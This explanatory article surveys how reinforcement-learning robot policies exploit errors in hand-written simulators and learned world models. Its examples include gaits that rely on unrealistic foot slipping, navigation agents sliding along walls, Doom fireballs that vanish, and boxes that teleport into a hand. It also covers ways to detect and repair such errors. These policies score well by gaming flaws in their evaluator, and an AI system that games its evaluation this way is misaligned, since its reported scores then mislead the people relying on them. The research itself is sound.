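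When an optimiser searches a simulator for high scores, the reasons for a high score can change, and the correlation between simulated and real performance may weaken among the top-scoring policies. Kaufmann and colleagues' fastest drone controller under idealised physics, for example, failed under more realistic aerodynamics. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation on four object-handling tasks, with slightly higher scores in simulation, but no optimiser had searched that simulator for a high score. Its policies had learned by imitating demonstrations, and the tests began from situations like those in the simulator's training data.

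### Why more tests in the same simulator do not help

Suppose an engineer doubts the bounding gait from the first example, which scored 10 in simulation and 3 in reality, and runs it another 10,000 times in the simulator. The average gets closer to 10. More runs reduce random variation in the estimate of S, but they don't change the difference between S and R.

Testing a policy under new random conditions can show that its high score was luck, but cannot reveal a mechanism that the simulator leaves out of every run.

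*Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes training a one-legged robot to do a front flip. A real motor produces less torque the faster it turns, but many simulators give it fixed limits on torque and speed. A policy trained with fixed limits completed the flip in its own simulator. When the team added realistic limits to the simulator, the same policy rotated too slowly and landed before completing the flip. A policy trained with the realistic limits completed the flip on the physical robot.

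A world model may also become wrong without any internal sign. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) changed the friction under a simulated walker until its gait collapsed. They tracked how far the world model's imagined motion departed from a simple formula for movement that ignores forces. This measure stayed flat while the policy's real reward fell sharply. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a model trained on the standard task has had little chance to learn what friction does.

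Engineers often test a policy in a second simulator. For example, *Control of Humanoid Robots with Parallel Mechanisms using Differential Actuation Models* (2025) describes a walking policy trained in Isaac Sim and then run in MuJoCo to check that it did not depend on Isaac Sim's quirks.

A good score in a second simulator can also be misleading. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a policy trained with a simplified model of the robot's body. The policy did well in simulation with the full model but transferred poorly to the physical robot.

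Only real trials measure R directly, but simulation can reduce the number needed. An engineer can run the same policy under the same conditions in simulation and on real hardware, estimate the simulator's average error from these pairs, and use it to correct the average of a much larger number of simulated runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines real and simulated trials to give guaranteed limits on a policy's real performance, and reports that this reduces hardware testing by over 20 to 25 per cent. The correction applies only to the policy tested, because the simulator's error may be different for another policy.

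### From a wrong score to a broken machine

A simulated gear breaks only if somebody programs it to. The flipping robot's policy ran the knee motor close to its limit around take-off, and in early hardware tests the landing forces broke a gear. Kang, Kim and colleagues then penalised heavy loads on the joints in simulation. With that penalty alone, a policy that overloaded the joints could still score well, because an impact is so brief that it takes little off the score for a whole run. So they also gave each dangerous overload a 50 per cent chance of ending the run, which penalised overloads more heavily without stopping the policy from exploring.

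Success rates can hide this kind of risk. The study of humanoids getting up compared its policy with an earlier method that ignored limits on torque and control. The two succeeded about equally often in simulation, but the earlier method's movements were so unstable that the researchers judged it unsafe to run on the robot. In this case, simulated measures of smoothness and safety were enough to reveal the danger before any hardware test.

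Engineers can also limit force outside the policy. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot arm whose controller capped torque only on the real machine, because capping it during training made learning worse. The cap protects the motors, but it makes the real arm behave differently from the simulated one whenever the policy's actions would require more torque than the cap allows.

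Other precautions depend less on predicting what the policy will do. *SLIM* (2025), which used a four-legged robot with an arm, first tested the arm and legs separately and kept the robot on a leash until its policy became more reliable. It also used a fixed stopping routine, which prevented damage in most cases. With a small, weak robot such as the Khepera, the danger may be slight anyway.

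## Robots trained in hand-written simulators: what the experiments show

Finding where a simulator's errors lie takes a lot of robot time, because it means running bad policies on the hardware as well as good ones. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, did this for a small four-legged robot, covering its whole range of gaits in 5,500 trials on the robot and again in 5,500 trials in a simulator.

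### Every gait of a four-legged robot, simulated and real

Mouret and colleagues made the search small enough to map by giving each gait only two settings, p₁ and p₂, both between 0 and 1. The robot has two motors per leg, and each motor follows the wave

angle = 75° × [±p₁ − p₂ sin(2πt − φ)].

Here t is time, p₁ shifts the centre of the swing (in opposite directions for the two diagonal pairs of legs) and p₂ sets its width. The delay φ makes the lower half of each leg trail the upper half by a quarter of a cycle. A gait's score is the distance the robot covers in 10 seconds.

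They first evolved gaits in the simulator in the usual way, ten times, and tested the best gait from each run on the robot. These gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm in reality. The best gaits on the real robot cover about 1,500 mm, so the search had missed much better ones.

The two maps help to explain this. The simulated map has four main peaks, while the real one seems to have one. Their high-scoring zones share only a small area around a single peak. Gaits in one corner of the map score very well in simulation but very badly on the robot. Yet many other gaits cover more than 900 mm in both, about as far as hand-tuned ones. An optimiser that settles in the bad corner has missed gaits that would have worked, which is exploitation in the strict sense.

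Large favourable errors are concentrated among the high scorers here, partly because a distance can't be negative, so the simulator can't overrate a gait by more than its simulated score. A gait that covers 100 mm in simulation is overrated by 100 mm at most. This limit allows larger errors at higher scores, but it doesn't explain why the simulator was wrong across so much of the high-scoring area, where it could have been accurate.

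Mouret and colleagues mainly blame the contact model, which could not accurately reproduce slipping feet. They add that dynamic gaits are harder to simulate than more static ones because the robot is often off balance, and small inaccuracies matter more when a system is unstable. They offer this as an explanation and do not report separate errors for the two kinds of gait. If it is right, a search for speed will tend to find gaits that the simulator models poorly, since they observe that the best gaits in simulation are often highly dynamic and rely on unrealistic effects.

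This result comes from one robot, one simulator and two adjustable numbers. An optimiser adjusting a neural network's thousands of weights has far more ways to reach an error in the simulator, but nobody could map that whole search space on hardware.

### Learning where the simulator is accurate

Mouret and colleagues used the simulator's accurate region to find better gaits. Their method, the transferability approach, learns to predict how closely a gait's simulated motion will match its real motion. It works as follows:

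1. An evolutionary algorithm breeds a population of 40 gaits in simulation for 200 generations.
2. Every 20 generations, the researchers run one gait on the robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest of the population. They measure how far the robot's real path departs from the simulated path.
3. A predictor uses these measurements to estimate the mismatch for every other gait.
4. The algorithm selects for simulated distance and predicted agreement together. At the end, the researchers take the fastest gait whose predicted agreement exceeds a threshold they have set.

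The predictor is simple. It describes each gait by three features of its simulated behaviour: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and the final heading. If the tested gaits have mismatches m₁, m₂ and so on, the estimate for a new gait is the weighted average

m = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …)/(w₁ + w₂ + …),

where a tested gait gets a larger weight the more its features resemble those of the new one.

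With about ten real trials per search, this method produced gaits that covered nearly the same distance in simulation and reality. They also went further on the robot than gaits from any alternative tried, including searching directly on the robot with 20 trials, and searching in simulation and then adjusting the winner on the robot. The method did not find the fastest gait in simulation or on the robot, but it increased speed on the robot by accepting somewhat slower simulated gaits that agreed better with reality.

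Predicting that a gait will not transfer from the simulator to the robot can be much easier than predicting its real score. Many simulated robots, for instance, bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a limit on the height of the robot's centre would rule out those gaits. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) describes two main ways for a robot to learn in a dozen or so trials: using prior knowledge, such as a simulator, and building a model from the trials. A model that predicts distance from ten trials has to learn a lot of mechanics from very little data. In the experiment, models that predicted distance did not do significantly better than searching directly on the robot.

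The predictor can also be wrong, and the search then favours gaits whose agreement the predictor overestimates. Testing gaits from the current population reduces this risk because the new measurements come from the region the search has reached.

### Robots that cut corners by sliding along walls

The quadruped's errors came from contact in general, but *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) traced much of another simulator's error to one setting. The simulator, Habitat, models building interiors and had hosted a public competition in 2019 in which virtual robots had to drive to a given point in an unfamiliar building. Kadian and colleagues asked whether a policy that did better in Habitat would also do better on a real robot.

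They trained nine navigation policies by reinforcement learning in other virtual buildings. They then set up a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles in three layouts, scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. Each policy drove five routes in each layout three times, both on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, and in the virtual copy. That made 405 simulated runs and 405 real ones, and the real runs took about 40 hours.

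A run counted as a success if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal and signalled that it had arrived. A stricter score, called SPL, was 0 for a failed run. For a successful run, it was the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the robot's path, capped at 1.

To compare the two worlds, Kadian and colleagues used what they call the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the policies' simulated scores Sᵢ and real scores Rᵢ:

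r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²],

where S̄ and R̄ are the averages. It equals 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and is near 0 if simulated scores do not predict real ones. A simulator that overrates every policy by the same amount can still have a correlation of 1, which is reasonable for a measure meant to help people choose between policies.

With the competition's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. The correlation for SPL was 0.60, and the simulator ranked nine of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

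One reason was that Habitat slid robots along a wall when they hit it, instead of stopping them. Many video games do the same because it makes control smoother for human players. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to end. When a robot slid around an obstacle, this line could pass through the obstacle, so the recorded path could be shorter than any route open to a real robot. Kadian and colleagues call such paths "better than optimal". The real LoCoBot had bump sensors that forced it to stop on contact.

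The researchers then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random noise in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no noise, raised the correlation between simulated and real results from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.60 to 0.875 for SPL. It also cut the number of wrongly ordered pairs from nine to five. The competition's settings already had no noise, so the whole improvement came from turning sliding off. This changed the simulator's average error in the policies' SPL from about 0.10 too high to about 0.05 too low.

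The correlation of 0.844 is probably somewhat inflated. Kadian and colleagues chose it as the best of 22 results, using the same nine policies they report it for, so the optimiser's curse applies to it as well. The correlation also depended on the quality of the scan. Removing 5 per cent of the triangles that made up the virtual room's surfaces lowered it by 23 per cent. None of the nine policies had trained with exactly the settings that produced the best result. Policies trained with those settings might exploit some other fault in the simulator, and their correlation could be lower.

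### Did the policies learn to slide?

Kadian and colleagues say the policies learned to cheat. The table gives their SPL scores for each policy in the real room and in its virtual copy, which allow a partial check of that claim.

| What the policy sees | Sliding in training | Noise in training | Real | Simulated, sliding on | Simulated, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured depth | off | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
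| Measured depth | off | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth estimated from colour | off | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Depth estimated from colour | off | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Colour | off | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | off | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Measured depth | on | 0 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Depth estimated from colour | on | 0 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour | on | 0 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

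Two of the policies trained with sliding scored 0.80 in simulation but only 0.58 and 0.61 in reality, which looks like learned exploitation. But a simulator error can also raise a policy's score without any optimiser having sought it out. The largest gap in the table, 0.69 against 0.44, belongs to a colour-image policy trained without sliding, which had no chance to learn to exploit it. That policy presumably gained because the simulator lets any robot that bumps into a wall carry on, whether or not the robot has learned to use this.

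A fairer test is to compare how much each policy's score drops when sliding is turned off. In the virtual room, policies trained with sliding lost 0.20 on average, and those trained without it lost 0.13. In a set of furnished virtual buildings, the losses were 0.27 and 0.17. This suggests that training with sliding made the policies depend on it, beyond the benefit sliding gives any policy that bumps into obstacles.

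But the three policies trained with sliding were also trained without noise, while the other six were trained with it. Noise may teach a policy to recover when a move does not go as planned, such as when the robot hits a wall and stops. Training policies with and without sliding at the same noise level would separate the two effects.

The errors also did less harm to the choice of policy than the low correlations suggest. The policy with the highest simulated SPL, 0.81 with sliding on, performed best on the real robot. But two policies that scored 0.80 in simulation did much worse in reality.

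### Telling exploitation from other causes of failed transfer

A policy can fail on a real robot without exploiting the simulator. Engineers may have modelled the robot badly, or the policy may never have trained in conditions like the real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues sort the sources of the reality gap into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which describes a robot hand that grasps and handles objects using force, gives typical examples. A simulator often gives the policy an object's exact position, which a real robot has to estimate. It may also leave out the play between a motor's gears, friction that makes a joint stick, or a delay before the motor responds.

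The table lists observations that would help an engineer to distinguish these causes from exploitation.

| Cause | Example | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dynamics, including motors | The simulator omits play in the gears | Replayed commands move the simulated robot differently, even if they come from a simple controller that no optimiser has touched |
| Sensing | A camera misjudges where an object is | The real robot succeeds when external equipment gives it the true position |
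| Unfamiliar situation | The floor slopes, but every training floor was flat | The policy also fails in the simulator once engineers recreate the situation there |
| Faulty success test | The program counts an object as placed before the robot lets go | People who watch the recordings disagree with the score |
| Exploitation | The robot slides along walls | Correcting one fault lowers the simulated score, and lowers it most for policies trained with the fault |

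Exploitation and ordinary inaccuracy overlap, because a policy can only exploit a simulator that gets something wrong. In exploitation, the search has also favoured policies that benefit from the error. The simulator should therefore overrate optimised policies more than others, and the gap should tend to grow as training continues. An engineer could check this by saving the policy at intervals during training and running each version on the robot. If the simulated score keeps climbing while the real one stalls or falls, exploitation is likely, though a policy that overfits to its training situations can produce the same pattern. Recreating the real conditions in the simulator would help to distinguish the two.

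It also helps to check whether the policy puts the robot in situations the simulator's makers never tested. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined policies in a simulator learned from recordings of a four-legged robot. Policies that almost never fell in this simulator, but fell in all 80 test episodes in a physics engine, had strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the original developers' policy.

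In 2025, Kang, Kim and colleagues taught their one-legged robot to do a front flip. The first policy succeeded only while the simulated motors kept their full torque at high speed, so it fits the description of exploitation fairly well.

Faults in a physics engine can also count against a policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) tested more than ten robot policies in simulation and found that the engine frequently flung away objects that the robot had placed correctly. In one run, a can went from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single physics step while the robot wasn't touching it, and the benchmark recorded a failure. Video doesn't show the cause because the whole event happens between two frames. The paper's software records every physics step and flags any object that starts to move faster than gravity or the robot's touch could explain. It then replays the run exactly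 and repeats it with one simulation setting changed.

These errors are unfavourable, so they are not exploitation. But the engine that throws a can off a shelf could also throw one onto it, and an optimiser rewarded for getting cans onto shelves could learn to exploit this. The same software might detect it, since it checks for impossible motion rather than failure.

### Successful transfer as counterevidence

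Many policies trained entirely in simulation now work on real robots at the first attempt. Walking policies routinely do, and *Closing the Reality Gap* reports the same for force-based grasping with a robot hand, which involves many of the contacts that simulators model least accurately. Optimising in a simulator therefore does not inevitably produce policies that fail in reality.

Robots that work well after training in a simulator show that engineers can often stop optimisers from exploiting its errors, at least for tasks they have worked on for some time. They are weaker evidence that optimisers leave those errors alone. A robot can work well and still do worse than it did in simulation, for example by succeeding in 99 per cent of simulated trials but only 80 per cent of real ones. Many of the successful teams had also corrected their simulators or changed their training after earlier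 policies failed. The racing drone Swift needed measurements from real flights, and a robot trained to do flips needed a better motor model and penalties for overloading its joints. These successes don't show what happens when an optimiser searches an uncorrected simulator, or searches a corrected one much harder than before.

### What a high correlation with reality proves

In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built simulated rooms from panoramic photographs. They tested four robot-learning methods both in simulation and on a real robot, using three tasks: setting tableware, opening a microwave and folding cloth. They scored each method in familiar conditions, with a new room, with a new object and with both, which gave 16 pairs of average scores. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.91. In all four cases, the methods ranked in the same order in simulation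 as on the real robot, apart from one tie.

This is good evidence that the simulator can be used to compare methods of this kind. But all four methods learn by imitating demonstrations, so no optimiser had searched the simulator for a high score, and there was no particular reason to expect the policies to contain behaviour that the simulator scores too highly. The same is true of the policies in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*.

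The 16 pairs may not compare the same policies. Lu and colleagues describe training on 100 demonstrations per task for the simulated tests and on 50 human demonstrations for the real ones. If they trained the two sets of policies separately, as this suggests, the correlation shows that a method that learns well in their simulator also learns well in reality, but it doesn't measure the error S − R for any single policy.

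Averaging over tasks also hid some errors. In cloth folding, all 16 simulated success rates were higher than the real ones, averaging 47 per cent in simulation and 28 per cent in reality. For the microwave task, the simulated average was 59 per cent and the real one 71 per cent. These errors largely cancel when the three tasks are combined, so the overall averages differ by less than two percentage points. An optimiser working on cloth folding alone would be using a simulator that consistently overestimated success.

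A correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose real scores have a standard deviation of σR and simulator errors are independent of them, with a standard deviation of σe. Then

r = σR/√(σR² + σe²).

A correlation of 0.91 implies that σe is about 0.46 times σR, if all the scatter comes from simulator error. For a group of policies whose real scores are only a quarter as spread out, such as the best few from a long search, errors of the same size would reduce the correlation to about 0.48. Studies that mix weak and strong methods, or easy and hard conditions, will therefore report higher correlations than an engineer should expect when choosing between the best few policies. *Interactive World Simulator* included partly trained versions of its policies, which probably raised its correlation in a similar way.

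This calculation assumes that the finalists' errors are no larger than those of other policies, but results from the four-legged robot suggest that they can be. The ten winning gaits of Mouret and colleagues covered similar distances in simulation, with a standard deviation of 55 mm, but very different distances on the real robot, with a standard deviation of 425 mm.

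## Policies trained inside learned world models

A learned simulator has an edge wherever its training data ends. Many different networks would fit that data equally well but predict different things beyond it, so the simulator's predictions there depend partly on arbitrary details of its design and training.

A learned world model's errors may not be visible in its output. If an error in a physics engine flings a can off a shelf, the motion breaks a physical law, which a program can check. But a learned model can generate a video of a gripper closing on a can and lifting it when the real gripper would have missed, and the same check would not catch the error because the motion shown is physically possible.

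Disagreement between several predictions for the same actions may be a sign that a world model is inaccurate. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) compared this spread with the actual error in two world models of a humanoid robot. A ratio of spread to error near 1 would make the spread a fair guide to the error. The ratio was 0.67 for their large model and 0.28 for a small one, which they call "confidently wrong". When they used small models of this type as the simulator in three tasks, the resulting policies failed all ten real-world trials of each task.

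### Fireballs that never form

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave the first clear demonstration of a policy exploiting a learned simulator. In the paper's version of the video game Doom, monsters across a room throw fireballs that the agent has to dodge. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

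They built the simulator and the policy in four steps:

1. An agent that moved at random played 10,000 games, which they recorded.
2. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers.
3. A second network, with a memory of earlier pictures, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die.
4. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the 1,088 weights of a simple policy so that it survived as long as possible in the second network's predictions. The real game played no part in this step.

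In early experiments, the policy learned to move in a way that, in some runs, stopped the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form, the policy moved in a way that made it vanish. Movement has no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually visit states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. They had also given the policy the second network's memory as an input, which they compare to letting a player see inside the game engine.

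Their remedy was to make the simulator more random. The second network gives probabilities for several possible next pictures, and a setting called temperature, τ, changes these probabilities before the program picks one. In the usual method, each probability p becomes proportional to

p^(1/τ).

The temperature also scales the random variation around each possibility. Suppose the network gives a monster a 10 per cent chance of firing. That chance is unchanged at a temperature of 1, falls to about 1 per cent at 0.5 and to one in 3.5 billion at 0.1, and rises to 13 per cent at 1.15.

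Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures and then tested it in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game | Simulator error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |
| Random policy | – | 210 | – |

The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation than the more dramatic result in the top row, because the policy's own movements produced the error. In the top row, at a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any policy would have survived, so the search had no basis for choosing among them, and the policy it found played the real game about as badly as random movement.

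Extra randomness makes an exploit harder to find, since a movement that makes a fireball vanish in one run may not do so in the next. It also makes the simulated game harder than the real one, which is why the policy trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the real game than in the simulated one. At 1.30, fireballs moved so unpredictably that the agent sometimes died through bad luck, and it learned less about dodging. The policy trained at 1.30 was also more cautious, and its scores in the real game varied much less between runs.

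For the Khepera robot, simulated noise worked best when it matched the noise measured on the real robot. In Doom, slightly more randomness than the network had learned worked best. Ha and Schmidhuber could only find this out by training a policy at each temperature, the setting that controls the randomness, and testing it in the real game.

### Video models that show too much success

Engineers often use video-generating world models to improve policies that have already learned a task by imitating people. These world models are trained mostly on videos of people succeeding. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) tested several such models on failed contact, such as a missed grasp, and found that they barely outperformed a predictor that assumes nothing changes.

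A model that has rarely seen a failed grasp tends to generate a successful one. In an experiment in *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), this was the most common mistake of models trained on human-collected data. *VLAW* (2026) calls the problem "over-optimism" and addresses it by adding recordings of the policy's own real attempts, including failures. Errors at the edges of these models therefore tend to favour the policy, so it can score too highly before any search has taken place.

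Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *GroundedDream*. They gave a video model recorded sequences of robot actions, some successful and some not, and had a separate network judge success from the generated videos. A failed sequence received a higher score than a successful one about 29 per cent of the time. They attribute this partly to the training loss, which averages over the whole picture. The contact between a gripper and an object covers only a few pixels, so it has little influence on that average.

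To correct this, they trained another network to tell generated videos from real recordings of the same actions, and used its judgements to improve the video model. This network compared features that reflect how a scene changes, and judged several seconds of video at a time. The share of wrongly ordered pairs fell to about 15 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also tested copies of a policy saved at different stages of training. Two uncorrected video models overestimated the copies' success, most of all for the weakest ones. The policies had not been optimised in those models, so this was not exploitation, but such overestimates make later training less effective. The team's reinforcement learning method generates several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that do better than the group's average, so it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt appears to succeed.

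*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) points out that a generated video can also show progress that the robot's commands would not have produced. A policy trained on such a video gets credit for the wrong actions. The paper therefore checks that the motion in a video matches the commands before using the video for training.

### A box that jumps into the hand

Amigo and colleagues trained policies from scratch in a world model, without demonstrations. In their hardest task, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They first recorded 16.5 hours of the robot handling objects without a fixed goal, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter video model on the recordings.

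The policy found at least two exploits. In one, the robot moved its hand into the pose it would have when lifting the box, and the box teleported into its grasp. This suggests that the model had learned to associate the pose with a held box, which was usually correct in the recordings. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it as if pulled by an "invisible force".

The researchers then ran these policies on the real robot, where the box stayed put, and added the recordings to the training data. They repeated the cycle seven times, collecting between 0.19 and 1 hour of data each time and 4.4 hours in total. After each round, they started again from the model trained on the original 16.5 hours and trained it further on everything collected so far. In the repaired model, the box no longer moved in either situation.

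Running a policy that exploits the world model's errors is an efficient way to choose new data, because it takes the robot straight to those errors. People can also search for them. For another task, in which a four-legged robot pushed a cube into a goal, the team explored the world model with a virtual-reality headset and collected more data wherever the model behaved oddly. But a person may miss errors that an optimiser finds, such as a box appearing when the robot holds its empty hand in a lifting pose.

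The final policy lifted the real box in eight of ten trials, and a policy that imitated demonstrations did so in seven, a difference too small to show which is better. A policy trained in the same world model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded only once. PPO had also learned more slowly in simulation, so exploitation need not explain the poor result. Amigo and colleagues illustrate the repair with generated videos from before and after it, but these don't show how much the repair added to the real success rate.

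In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this kind of update a planned part of training. As a policy improves, it acts less like the policy recorded to train the world model, so a model that was accurate at the start can become unreliable. On a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, they recorded 1,500 runs of the starting policy, trained a world model on them and improved the policy inside it. They then recorded 1,000 runs of the improved policy, updated the model and continued training.

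Average success rose from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent. An earlier method that used all 2,500 recordings to train one fixed world model reached 50.9 per cent. The two methods also differed in their video models and in where simulated runs began, so the update may account for only part of the gap.

### Repairing a model by asking which prediction looks real

Real trials can be expensive or dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes using human judgement instead, since people easily notice errors such as an object passing through a wall. A person would see two predicted events and choose the more realistic one. Asking which event is better for the task could make the problem worse, because the person might choose one where the agent reaches its goal sooner by walking through a wall.

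Suppose the model gives the two events probabilities p₁ and p₂. The method treats

p₁/(p₁ + p₂)

as the model's predicted chance that a person will choose the first. If an agent walks into a wall, and the model gives a 20 per cent chance that it stops and a 60 per cent chance that it passes through, the formula gives a 25 per cent chance that a person will find stopping more realistic. When the person does choose stopping, training raises its probability relative to passing through. For longer sequences, the method multiplies the probabilities of the individual steps.

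A person could waste many answers on events the model already predicts well. RENEW therefore trains three models and most often selects questions about situations where the models disagree. After each round of questions, it updates the models and measures their disagreement again.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this in small mazes, using models each trained on 500 recorded moves. They then repaired the models with 1,600 comparisons, choosing the situations either at random or by disagreement. The table shows the percentage of moves the models predicted correctly.

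| Maze size | Before repair | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 comparisons chosen at random made the model less accurate, while the same number chosen by RENEW improved it. Each comparison provides little information, however. A model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to learn as much as it could from 1,000 recorded moves.

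A program that knew the correct next state gave the answers in these experiments instead of people, so it never made a mistake and could detect errors too small for a person to see. The researchers measured the accuracy of predictions but not the real scores of policies trained in the repaired models, so the experiments show that comparisons can correct a model, but not yet that they stop an optimiser from exploiting it. The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* implies that any remaining errors will nearly always leave some pair of policies in the wrong order. RENEW could also miss errors on which all three models agree.

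### Real success as training continues

Training in a faulty world model often still helps a real robot. Liu and colleagues tested their policies on four tasks, with 50 real trials of each. Reinforcement learning in the uncorrected video model raised the average success rate by 8 percentage points over the starting policy, and training in the corrected model raised it by 20.

Jiang and colleagues found something similar in three tasks on a robot arm. Success rose from 51.1 to 64.5 per cent with the earlier method, which took no special precautions against errors in the world model, and to 80.0 per cent with their own. On a second, less precise arm, the corresponding figures were 15.5, 18.9 and 28.9 per cent.

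*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) compares policies trained in a world model before and after the model was repaired. The repair used simulated examples of what different actions lead to from the same state. Each policy had 50 real trials in each of four scenes, with the objects in the same places for both, and the operator did not know which policy was running. The success rate was 46.0 per cent with the original model and 76.5 per cent with the repaired one. In the hardest scene, a two-step task with a cup and a banana, it rose from 14 to 62 per cent.

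A better world model produced a better policy here, but the weaker policy may have either exploited the original model's errors or learned less from its inaccurate videos. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by saving a policy at intervals and plotting its simulated and real success rates over the course of training. If exploitation grows with optimisation pressure, simulated success should keep rising after real success has started to fall.

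Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a world model to improve policies that had learned from ten or fewer demonstrations. They report that with prolonged training, a policy could keep improving in the world model while its real success rate fell, though they do not plot simulated and real success together. The effect was strongest when a policy kept returning to a narrow set of high-scoring simulated states. A small error in predicted depth or contact can decide whether a simulated grasp succeeds, and longer training gives the policy more time to learn to exploit such errors.

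They also saw policies exploit a world model and still work well on the robot. They suggest this is because some exploits start from situations that never occur in reality. If a policy learns a useless response to a bowl that suddenly vanishes, that response does no harm on a real table, and the same training can also teach the policy a better way to grasp.

The data used to build the world model made a large difference. Yin and colleagues had a robot play with objects for 30 hours, following instructions generated by another AI model. This produced many more slips, collisions and missed grasps than human demonstrations did. Training a policy in the resulting world model improved its real-world success by up to 65 per cent. When the world model was built from demonstrations instead, training became unstable as the policy exploited failures the model did not predict, and real-world success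 fell.

Real trials are slow, which may be why plots of this kind are hard to find. Yin and colleagues ran each saved policy 20 times on the robot. If a policy's true success rate is 50 per cent, 20 trials give a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a small decline would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### When training fails in a perfect simulator

Some failures that researchers had blamed on exploitation have a different cause. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned world model in several standard tasks with the true dynamics. Training then failed badly in most of the tasks, although it should have become easier with no simulator error left to exploit.

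They studied methods for learning from a fixed set of recordings, with no further access to the real system. These methods train a policy on short simulated runs. Each run starts from a recorded state and stops after k steps, before prediction errors have had time to build up. The program can't see what would have happened next, so it relies on a learned estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. It updates this estimate with the rule

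Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there and γ is the discount factor.

The update corrects the estimate for s, using the estimate for s′ as if it were right. If runs start from recorded states and last five steps, a doorway exactly five steps from the nearest recorded state can only be reached at the end of a run. The doorway therefore only ever appears as s′, and the program never directly corrects the estimate for it.

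If the doorway's estimated value is 50 when its true value is 0, then with γ = 0.99 and no other rewards, the state one step earlier gets a value of 49.5 and the one before that gets 49.0. The policy chooses actions with high estimates, so it moves toward the doorway. A neural network's estimates for different states affect one another, so raising the earlier values can raise the doorway's value again, and the estimates can grow without limit.

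Sims and colleagues call such places edge-of-reach states. The table shows a leading method's scores (higher is better) on some of the benchmark's tasks.

| Simulated body and data | Learned model | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |

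The half-cheetah results hardly changed, so the failure is not universal. The method normally penalises a policy for entering states where the world model is uncertain. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recordings, where uncertainty is high, so the penalty had kept policies away from them by accident. Using the true dynamics removed the uncertainty, and with it the penalty.

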